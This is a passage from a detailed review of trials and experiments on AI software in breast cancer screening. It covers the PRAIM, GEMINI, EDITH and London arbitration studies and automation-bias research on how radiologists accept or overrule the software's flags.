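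Most of the additional cancers were in situ. The detection rate of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry in PRAIM than in MASAI, where most of the additional cancers were invasive. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, acknowledge this but still call for "urgent efforts" to bring such software into screening guidelines. The increase in detection is believable but does not yet justify that urgency.

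They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms. In their model, readings fell by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group. No site tested this approach. The calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found among "normal" mammograms, but it cannot account for any that both the radiologists and the software missed.

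### GEMINI: senior readers review what colleagues have cleared

GEMINI hid the software's results from the first readers. At NHS Grampian's screening service in Aberdeen, mammograms had their usual double reading and arbitration while Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, scored the same images. If the readers cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with up to three suspicious areas outlined in yellow. They had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones.

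*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covered 10,889 women whose mammograms the service read between February and October 2023. Routine reading found 106 cancers. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 cleared mammograms, about one in eight of those in the study. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. A clinician told the recalled women about the software's part in the decision.

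The 11 cancers raised the detection rate by 10.4%, or about 1 per 1,000 women. Seven were invasive, all grade II or III, and the four in situ cancers were high or intermediate grade. The absence of low-grade cancers is mildly reassuring about overdiagnosis, but 11 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration. One of the routine readers had presumably wanted a recall in each case, and the arbitrator had decided against it, so the software reopened a question that a person had already raised. More than a third of the gain therefore came from correcting arbitration, and the rest came from cancers that both readers had cleared.

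A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch. Of these, 63% took no more than 30 seconds and another 26.5% took no more than a minute. Even if every timed review had taken the longest time in its band, the panel would have spent about 18 hours on all of them. With three senior readers present throughout, that would be about five hours of specialists' time for each cancer found. The reviews added to overall reading time because they came on top of all the ordinary readings, although de Vries and colleagues conclude that using the software this way does not increase it. The increase is modest for the cancers it found.

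The senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the flags. In 53.6% of these cases, the woman's earlier mammograms, which Mia did not use, showed that the area had not notably changed. Another 30.2% of the dismissed flags marked features that looked benign, and 7.0% marked calcium in blood vessels. A program that compared new images with old ones might spare the readers much of this work. Vara's program already uses earlier mammograms when they are available.

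De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers were willing to overrule the software. The readers were willing, but whether they were right won't be clear until three years of follow-up show how many of the dismissed women developed cancer.

### One threshold for few alerts, another for many

PRAIM and GEMINI found a similar number of cancers for each woman screened, but GEMINI needed far more reviews to do so:

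| | PRAIM, software group | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 10,889 |
| Who had cleared the images | one radiologist | the whole routine process |
| Who reconsidered them | the same radiologist | two or three senior readers |
| Mammograms reconsidered | 2,233 | 1,345 |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 | 55 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 |
| Mammograms reconsidered per cancer | 11 | 122 |
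| Cancers found this way per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The main reason is probably the threshold, since Vara's safety net covered 1.5% of mammograms and Mia flagged 14.6%. The programs and the women differed too, so the table can't be used to rank the two products. GEMINI allows a cleaner comparison, because de Vries and colleagues also calculated what would have happened with Mia at a stricter threshold. The senior readers would have had 896 reviews instead of 1,345, recalled 45 women instead of 55, and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The service has to decide whether finding the eleventh cancer justifies 449 more reviews and ten more recalls.

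The studies also differ in who reviewed the software's alerts. To act on an alert, PRAIM's radiologists had to reverse a decision they had made moments earlier, which people may be reluctant to do. GEMINI's senior readers had no decision of their own to defend, but they knew that colleagues had cleared the woman. None of these studies compared the two arrangements using the same software, so it is unclear which makes better use of an alert.

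### What GEMINI did live and what it simulated

GEMINI's 11 additional cancers were found during live screening, but its reductions in workload are simulated. De Vries and colleagues specified 17 ways of using Mia before they collected any data, and the service ran only one of them live, the extra review of flagged mammograms. For the other 16, they calculated what each would have produced from the recorded opinions of readers and software.

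Their main proposal combines the live review with a simulated saving. If the first reader and Mia both clear a mammogram, no second person reads it. For this purpose Mia runs at a more sensitive threshold, so that it clears fewer women. The changes below are relative to ordinary double reading:

| Arrangement | Evidence | Cancers found | Women recalled | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of flagged mammograms | live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
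| No second reader if the first reader and Mia both clear | simulated | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together | live and simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The 31% saving assumes that one senior reader does each extra review. In the study, two or three did, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%.

The simulation also assumes that first readers would behave as they did when they knew a second person would read every mammogram. If they were the only human to see most images, they might take more care, or they might rely on the software. GEMINI cannot show which, because its first readers never saw Mia's results and a colleague always read after them. The live part of the study may also have changed how people read. The service's ordinary detection rate was higher than in an earlier study at the same site, and de Vries and colleagues mention the readers' awareness of the evaluation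 as one possible reason, along with screening delays after the pandemic.

The savings would be smaller across a whole service, because mammograms outside Mia's intended use would still need two human readers. Mia did not process 1,260 of these. An IT fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the software. Their detection and recall rates were almost the same as other women's, so the fault probably did not distort the results, but it shows that a session timeout can accidentally remove the software's check.

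Mia also flagged more women than the 13.0% expected from earlier tests at the site. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating it, but the team did not have the time or the approvals. Some of the paper's authors were affiliated with Kheiron or DeepHealth, another company. The NHS and university members of the team did the analysis in a secure workspace that the vendor could not enter.

### EDITH's three arms

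EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is a randomised trial that will test arrangements of this kind in a planned 660,000 women at about 30 centres in the United Kingdom. Ministers announced the trial in February 2025 (UK government, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*), but recruitment began only on 23 November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals (NDTV, *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*). The trial has no results yet.

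The entry in a public register of clinical trials, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out the three arms:

| Arm | The software's role | Human readers | When a case goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | none | two | the readers disagree |
| Software as second reader | looks for cancer after one person has read the images | one | the reader and the software disagree |
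| Software as triage | scores the images before anyone reads them | one if the score is low, two if it is high | there is disagreement about recall, or the score is very high |

As in MASAI, readers in the triage arm know the software's result when they read. Unlike MASAI, EDITH sends every woman with a very high score to arbitration, so two readers cannot dismiss such a flag by themselves.

The investigators randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a clinic on a given day is in the same arm. They also randomly assign each centre a single program, with which it runs all three arms. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the two chief investigators, says the team has tested four systems for accuracy.

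Women join the trial unless they opt out. The invitation letter links to an explanation, and a woman can refuse by phone or email, when she books, or at the appointment itself. If she does, two people read her images without software. If she opts out after the appointment, the software may already have analysed her images, but the investigators will leave her data out of the results. A separate NHS scheme, the National Data Opt-Out, lets people refuse the use of their health records for research. It does not stop the software from analysing a woman's mammogram, so a woman who has signed up to it must still tell the screening centre if she objects.

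Each centre also has a short introductory phase in which two people read every mammogram and may consider the software's result. The phase lets staff check the installation and get used to the software before the trial's reading rules apply.

### Whether one expert or two decide

In May 2026, the University of Warwick promised women "final decisions about cancer detection made by at least two human experts" in its *Participant Information Sheet* (2026). It also said that one expert would check images with a low score. These statements are consistent only if "decisions about cancer detection" excludes most decisions to clear a woman.

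In the triage arm, if a woman has a low score but the one expert who reads her images wants to recall her, the disagreement goes to arbitration and at least one more expert takes part. If the expert also finds nothing wrong, the woman gets a normal result on one person's decision. The same happens in the second-reader arm when the reader and the software both clear her. If both flag her for recall, the promise would require another person to confirm the recall, although the register lists arbitration in that arm only for disagreements.

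So the promise is kept when the reader and the software disagree, but not when one reader and the software both clear a woman. That could be the case for most women in the two software arms, since NHS England describes the aim as having one specialist review most images. A woman reading the sheet could easily have believed that two people would review her images before she got a normal result.

The University of Warwick has since removed the sentence. Its current web page, *Information for the public*, states only that at least one human expert will look at all images, which is a weaker promise but accurate for all three arms. The page also no longer says the software is as accurate as a human expert, only that it is "accurate at finding cancer". The May sheet ruled out sharing data outside the UK, but the page allows technology companies to access the data from abroad to check that their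 products work, without taking it out of a secure system in the UK.

Taylor-Phillips's assurance that "all clinical decisions during EDITH will remain with NHS staff" is also compatible with a single reader, because it doesn't specify how many people will decide each woman's case.

### What EDITH can settle

EDITH has two primary outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, and the investigators will compare each software arm separately with double reading. They regard detecting 1 more cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, based on the difference seen in MASAI. They will accept up to 2 more recalls per 1,000 women, a margin they agreed with patient representatives and researchers. In an arm of 220,000 women, that would be up to 440 more recalls.

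The trial is large enough to estimate the difference in detection fairly precisely. If about 9 in 1,000 women have a cancer found at screening, as in England now, the margin of error on the difference between two arms would be roughly 0.6 per 1,000, before allowing for the grouping by clinic day. A true gain of 1 per 1,000 should therefore be clearly distinguishable from no gain. Showing that the gain is at least 1 per 1,000 would be much harder, but the hypothesis as worded on ISRCTN, read literally, requires that. It would help if the investigators clarified which of the two they intend to show before the results arrive.

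The recall margin may be hard to meet, since GEMINI's live review added about 5 recalls per 1,000 women, well above the limit. EDITH's second-reader arm may add fewer because it also removes one reader's false alarms. GEMINI's simulated combination left the recall rate almost unchanged, and EDITH will show whether that holds when readers know a colleague may not be reading the same mammogram.

EDITH also avoids some weaknesses of the earlier studies. Radiologists cannot choose which women get the software, as they could in PRAIM. If the software cannot read a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, two people read them and she still counts in her assigned arm. The results will therefore describe the whole service, including the women GEMINI left out. The investigators will also look at results by ethnicity and income group. They will study how readers' experience and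 time on task affect their performance, which could show whether people rely on the software more when tired.

Each centre uses only one program, so a difference between programs in the main trial could partly reflect differences between centres. To separate the two, the investigators will later compare the competing programs' accuracy on mammograms from the trial, without affecting any woman's care.

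The trial will take longer to show whether the additional cancers mattered, because its main analysis comes before the investigators have counted interval cancers. The final analysis will add interval cancers and the results of the next screening round, or more than three years of follow-up. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* gives the planned follow-up as four years after each screening episode closes. According to the register, the first women were due to join in May 2026 and the last in November 2028. Recruitment started more than six months late, and NHS England now expects it to take three years. The main results would then come in late 2029 at the earliest, and the interval cancer results around 2033.

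Screening services need readers before then. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said the trial could free up radiologists' time but would not be a quick fix. He said more than a fifth of the breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030, and that it has grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years.

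## The London arbitration study: when clinicians overrule the software

The results of EDITH's second-reader arm will depend largely on how often the human arbitrators side with the software. The most detailed British evidence on this comes from Warren and colleagues, who had mammography readers at two London screening centres arbitrate thousands of old cases, with Google's software replacing the second reader.

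### How the study worked

The researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women aged 50 to 70, half from each centre and mostly from 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the software could not process, for example because the women had breast implants or did not have exactly four images. They excluded another 44 for inadequate records, which left 45,602 women for the analysis.

Both arms of the study included every woman. The human arm used the recorded opinions of the two people who originally read her mammogram. The software arm kept the first reader's opinion but replaced the second reader's with the software's result. The researchers then applied each centre's arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrates only when the two readings disagree, while centre 2 arbitrates whenever either reading favours a recall. This produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the software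 arm, or 8,732 in all.

Twenty-two accredited readers arbitrated in pairs, outside working hours but at their usual workstations. Each pair first looked at the woman's images and any from her previous screen. They then saw the first reader's opinion and, in the software arm, a copy of the images with boxes around the areas the software had flagged as suspicious. This order let them form their own view first, which should limit automation bias. The boxes carried no scores, so an area just over the software's threshold looked the same as one far above it.

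Only one of the 22 had used such software before. Google trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases that showed the software's result alongside the true outcome.

### Why about half the cancers count as missed

Doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 of the women within 39 months of the mammogram. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, and the next screen, three years later, found the remaining 235.

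The long follow-up allows a study of old mammograms to test whether software finds cancers earlier. If the software flagged a cancer that both readers missed in 2016, the records would show it only as an interval cancer or as a cancer found at the next screen. A study that counted only the cancers found in 2016 would treat the flag as a false alarm.

Counting the 371 later cancers lowers sensitivity, because no reader could have seen some of them in 2016. A service that recalled all 352 women whose cancers the original screening found, but no other women with cancer, would have a sensitivity of only 48.7%.

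The table gives the number of women each arm would have recalled, calculated from the published percentages. "Before" means at least one of the two readings favoured recall.

| | Women | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | Software arm, before arbitration | Software arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
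| Cancer found at the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

### What arbitration gained and lost

In the software arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,860 women without cancer a recall. It also lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%, so the service would have recalled about 117 fewer women with cancer. Without arbitration, nearly 13% of all the women would have gone to an assessment clinic, compared with 3.9% with it.

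That works out at 33 women spared recall for each cancer dismissed. Of the women whom the arbitrating readers sent back to routine screening, 2.9% were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. Arbitration did well at deciding whom to recall. About one in four women recalled in England has cancer, so few services would choose to recall a group in which the figure is one in 34. Most of the 117 cancers were also ones that the original readers had not found.

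But arbitration also removed nearly all of the software's advantage. Before arbitration, the software arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm. Afterwards the lead was nine, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). This was enough to show that the software arm was not worse by more than 5 points, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

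They used the same 5-point margin for specificity, where it is very lenient. If specificity had fallen 5 points from the human arm's 96.5%, false recalls would have more than doubled, and the software arm would still have been close to passing. Specificity was actually 0.3 points higher in the software arm, and Warren and colleagues accept that a smaller margin would have been possible.

Arbitration matters for interpreting a companion paper on the same software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that using the software as the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%, but this calculation does not include arbitration. It also reports that the software alone flagged 25% of interval cancers at five screening services. O'Hare repeats the 25% figure in *New research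 conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, Imperial College London's announcement of the two papers. In the arbitration study, only 12 of 136 women with interval cancers (8.8%) would have been recalled in the software arm after readers made the final decision, compared with 8 in the human arm.

### The 93 cancers that the software flagged and readers dismissed

Of the 117 cancers missed at arbitration in the software arm, 24 had been flagged only by the first human reader. The software had flagged the other 93. Of those, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen.

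These 13 cases are the clearest mistakes, because the original service had recalled those women and confirmed their cancers. But the readers made such mistakes just as often without the software, dismissing 26 of the cancers found at the original screen in the human arm and 24 in the software arm.

The other 80 are harder to judge. One way is to compare how often readers dismissed the software's flags in different groups of women. The software flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screen, and the readers dismissed 4% of those flags. It also flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the readers dismissed 74% of those flags. They were clearly very good at separating visible cancers from false alarms. But they dismissed 76% of the roughly 105 flags on women whose cancer appeared later, about the same proportion as for women without cancer. The readers' judgement added almost nothing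 to the software's flag for these later cancers, presumably because they could see little or nothing on the scans.

In many cases the software had not found the cancer either. Radiologists or consultant radiographers who were not arbitrating had marked the true location for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the software marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
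| One of the woman's cancers but not the other | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

The flags for the 36 women in the last row count as correct only because the women turned out to have cancer elsewhere in their breasts. The software flagged 7% of women without cancer, so it would probably have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance, even if it had detected no sign of their disease. Two Google managers write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) that the readers "mistakenly overruled the AI's correct recall decisions" in all 93 cases, but the readers were right to reject the marked area in these 36.

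Where the software did mark the cancer, its false marks may have made the cancer harder to spot, because a reader who has dismissed two obviously harmless marks has some reason to doubt the third. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms probably influenced these decisions too. They were available for 75% of the 93 women but only about half of all arbitrations in the software arm. Readers reported that the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them. They knew that the software did not use earlier mammograms. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, which is also why GEMINI's senior readers dismissed most flags, but a slow-growing cancer may also look unchanged. The evidence is weaker because Warren and colleagues did not report how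 many of the cancers that readers did recall had earlier images.

A Norwegian study shows how useful it normally is to compare mammograms with earlier images. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 mammograms that two programs had scored in their highest 5%, all from women who had no cancer in the following six years. Two radiologists classed 93% of the mammograms as plainly negative when they had earlier images to compare, but only 58% when they did not. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which may have raised both figures. About 70% of the programs' marks were on calcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that are usually benign. In London, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said that Google's software flagged too many calcifications.

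Readers' dissatisfaction explains less. They were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the software arm. But a reader who has just overruled a flag will naturally rate it poorly, so the rating is mostly a repeat of the same disagreement. The readers also did not reject the software outright. When asked how far they trusted its information, 15 of the 21 chose "somewhat" and only one chose "not at all".

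A Swedish trial gives more reason to suspect that readers hold software to a stricter standard than they hold colleagues to. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) studied consensus discussions about mammograms that software or radiologists had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the discussions led to a recall for 4.6% of women flagged by the software alone and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Cancer was found in 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the software alone, but in only 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from a single radiologist. Multiplied together, these figures imply that about 1 in 100 of the software's lone flags led to a cancer diagnosis, about twice the rate for a lone radiologist's flags.

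So the Swedish readers could probably have found more cancers with the same number of recalls by recalling more of the women flagged by the software and fewer of those flagged by their colleagues. The readers presumably recalled the most convincing cases, so the cancer rate among the women they dismissed was probably below 22%. The investigators plan to count interval cancers among the dismissed women, which would show how many cancers the readers missed under the stricter standard.

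### What to do when the software marks an area that looks normal

A reader can sometimes see nothing suspicious even when the software has marked the right place. In a second Norwegian study, *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 61 women with cancer. At least one of two programs had given each woman a score in its highest 10% both two and four years before her diagnosis.

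Four years before diagnosis, one program had marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of 43 women, and the other in 27 of 47. The radiologists knew where each cancer would appear, yet in 89% of these correctly marked cases they saw either nothing there or only a non-specific change. Two years before diagnosis, the figures were still 89% for one program and 83% for the other.

These results suggest that the programs can pick up real signs that people cannot see. However, the researchers chose the 61 women because the programs had scored them highly twice. Each program gave two high scores to only about one in six of the 281 women who had cancer and two earlier screens. The researchers also estimate that about 93% of mammograms in the highest 10% of scores do not show cancer.

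A reader who sees nothing in the marked area must therefore choose between clearing the woman and recalling her without a specific suspicion to report to the clinic. If the London figures hold, clearing her will be right about 24 times in 25, because 93 of about 2,400 dismissed flags were on women with cancer. According to the news site Green Prophet, a review led by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, concludes that it is not yet clear how clinicians should respond to such a score.

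Better information from the software might help. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, naming the type of abnormality, using earlier mammograms and reducing the number of false marks. The confidence value seems the most useful of these when an area looks normal, because it gives the reader a reason to recall the patient even if they cannot see anything wrong. It would work only if someone had checked how often areas with a given value turn out to be cancer. Explaining what the software detected could help a reader who overlooked a visible sign, but probably not when the pattern is too faint for the human eye.

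### Whether recall would have found the cancers earlier

Even if the readers had recalled all 93 women, the clinics would not have found 93 cancers, because a doctor needs a target before taking a biopsy. For the 36 women with boxes only in the wrong place, staff might have examined the marked area, found it harmless and sent them home falsely reassured. Some of the 48 women with at least one correctly marked cancer would also have had normal tests, because the cancer was still too small or did not show up on ultrasound.

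Reviews of interval cancers help estimate how many were visible earlier. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 such cancers in women screened with layered X-ray images. Radiologists who reviewed the previous screens judged that 17% of the cancers had been plainly visible and another 22% had shown subtle but significant signs. They saw only non-specific signs in 20% and nothing in 41%. An ordinary recall would be most likely to help women in the first two groups.

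Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with an injected contrast agent can find cancers that a mammogram does not show. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes another Swedish trial, which used a different program to select women with a clear mammogram but a score in the highest 6.9%. Among the 559 women who had an MRI scan, doctors found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000 scans. Most were invasive, with a median size of 13 mm. In an earlier Dutch trial that selected women for their very dense breast tissue, the rate was 16.5 per 1,000.

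This is the best evidence that acting on a high score can be worthwhile when nobody can see anything wrong. However, 523 of the 559 women scanned had no cancer diagnosed. The scans led to further investigation for 95 women, 71 of whom had a biopsy. Only about a third of the invited women agreed to take part. Salim and colleagues had not yet reported whether the scans reduced advanced cancers, the trial's main outcome, and some of the cancers found might never have caused harm.

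In the London study, offering MRI to every woman whose software flag the readers had dismissed would have meant about 2,400 scans, or one for every 19 women screened. If MRI had revealed all 93 cancers, the yield would have been 39 per 1,000 scans. MRI might have missed some of these cancers and found others that had not surfaced within 39 months. A service could offer fewer scans by limiting them to women with the highest scores, or it could invite women with dismissed flags back after one year instead of three. Neither London centre tested such a policy, and its effect on survival is unknown.

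### Half the reading, but more arbitration

The software arm needed half as many first and second readings. Allowing for the women whose images the software could not process, who would still need two human readers, the reduction was 46%. But the number of arbitrations rose at both centres:

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | disagreements | all proposed recalls |
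| Human readings, human arm | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Human readings, software arm | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, software arm | 2,158 (+142%) | 3,125 (+22%) |

The increase was much larger at centre 1, where two human readers had rarely disagreed. One likely reason is that the second reader there could see the first reader's opinion, which the software did not take into account. At centre 2, all proposed recalls already went to arbitration, so replacing a reader with the software changed less.

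Warren and colleagues estimate that the software would save 36% of reading time at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. With that assumption, the counts in the table give savings of only about 33% and 34%. Kelly and colleagues used the same assumption for five services and calculated a saving of 32%. A saving of about a third would still be substantial, but some services allow radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate. In those services, the software would save radiographers' time while giving radiologists more work.

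The number of arbitrations also depends on the software's threshold, which can go out of date. Kelly and colleagues ran the software at the same two London services in the winter of 2023–24, without showing anyone its results. They had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers wanted to recall 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were probably one cause of the software's high rates. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. In live use, each extra flag would have led to another arbitration until someone corrected the threshold.

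### How readers might behave with real patients

The readers knew that recalling a woman would cause her no anxiety and take up no clinic appointment, and that dismissing a cancer would do no harm. This could have made them more or less willing to recall women than they would be at work, and the study cannot show which. But the same readers arbitrated both arms under the same conditions, so any effect should partly cancel out in the comparison.

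Google developed the software, trained the readers to use it and employs several of the paper's authors, although public money from England's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study. The researchers had agreed beforehand on the rules for choosing the threshold, and they prominently reported that arbitration had removed most of the software's lead, a result unfavourable to the company. A more practical concern is that Siemens equipment makes up 16% of the machines in the English programme but produced only 0.9% of the examinations used to train the software. Sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower in the software arm than in the human arm, though with only 35 cancers this could be due to chance.

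Readers might also learn to use the software better with practice. Warren and colleagues suggest showing them which of its flags turned out to be cancer. That feedback could come within weeks for a cancer found at the clinic, but it could take three years for the interval and next-round cancers, which made up 80 of the 93 dismissed.

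## Experiments in which the software gives readers wrong advice

The London readers dismissed 93 cancers that the software had flagged. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and accept the software's advice when it is wrong. A reader who always did this would delay the result without correcting any of the software's errors. This mistake is hard to measure in ordinary screening, because cancers are rare and a missed one may take years to be discovered. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they know in advance which of the software's answers are wrong.

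### Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

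| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience made a difference almost only when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a screening service would tend to cause more needless recalls.

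These figures include both errors copied from the software and any the radiologists would have made unaided. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway. A wrong rating may not change the woman's care, since "normal" and "benign" both return her to routine screening.

Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans on which the software marked a harmless feature as unremarkable when they read without the software, but only 23.3% when they read with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the software. Each percentage is based on only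 30 readings.

### Cancers the software does not mark

Clearing a woman with cancer because the software has not marked it is more dangerous than accepting a wrong mark, which usually leads to a needless test. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers do this, using a real product made by the company Lunit and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 women without cancer whom it had flagged.

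For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. But for the 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they recalled fewer of these women with the software than without it.

According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Paola Clauser, a Viennese radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, credits the readers with good judgement about the false alarms. Deference to the software could also explain both results. Readers who drop a suspicion because the software did not mark the area, or gave it a low score, will recall fewer healthy women and miss more of the cancers that the software missed. In one example that fits this explanation, from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software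 put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did when they saw the marks.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times per second with the software and 0.47 times without it. This suggests a slightly less thorough search, but a 6% difference seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. The readers always did the unaided round first, so they may have become more reluctant to recall for reasons unrelated to the software.

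Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. This is sensible only up to a point, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, and the London study suggests that several false marks can make readers doubt a true one.

### When the first reader may be a machine

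Readers in these experiments might have deferred to the software partly because they would defer to any earlier opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) directly compared deference to software with deference to radiologists, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and Breast-SlimView, a program from the French company Hera-MI, acted as first readers. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers, who saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision.

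For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks on a case came from the software or from a radiologist. They also randomly chose whether to reveal the source. All the marks appeared as plain boxes, so readers could not tell the source from their shape.

| | Software read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first reader alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
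| Sensitivity of the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the first reader alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity of the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the final figures for the software-first cases to the software, which overstates the software's specificity.

The second readers mainly removed false alarms when the software had read first, and mainly added missed cancers when a radiologist had. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the software had read first (odds ratio 2.14, interval 1.45 to 3.15), mostly because the second readers removed more of its false alarms. But the software had raised so many false alarms that overall accuracy was still lower, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a radiologist had read first.

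Second readers also corrected an error more often when they knew who had read first (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%; p = 0.029). According to the abstract, this was because they knew the first reader was a machine, but in the results section it is an effect of knowing the first reader's identity, whether human or machine. Some of the benefit may therefore come from knowing whose work one is checking.

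Sossavi and colleagues, whose affiliations include Hera-MI, present their results as contrary to the usual worry about automation bias. The second readers were sceptical, but they did not correct most of the first reading's errors. With each breast counted separately and both kinds of first reader combined, they left 201 of 394 false alarms in place and found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reading had missed. Some of those cancers would have been hard for anyone to see, and nobody did a second reading without marks, so it is unclear how many the readers missed because there was no box around them.

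### Ignoring correct advice

In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the software had correctly marked, but none dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. The software's many false marks are a likelier cause than prejudice against the machine, because in six of the 13 readings the reader did not know where the mark came from. The cancers missed in the final decision were also mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. False marks may also have led readers to dismiss some of the cancers in London.

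A reader who both copies the software's misses and rejects some of its correct marks can do worse than the reader or the software would alone. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the software and a reader working alone each detect 80 of the cancers. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Found among the 80 marked cancers | Found among the 20 unmarked cancers | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone, errors unrelated to the software's | 64 | 16 | 80 |
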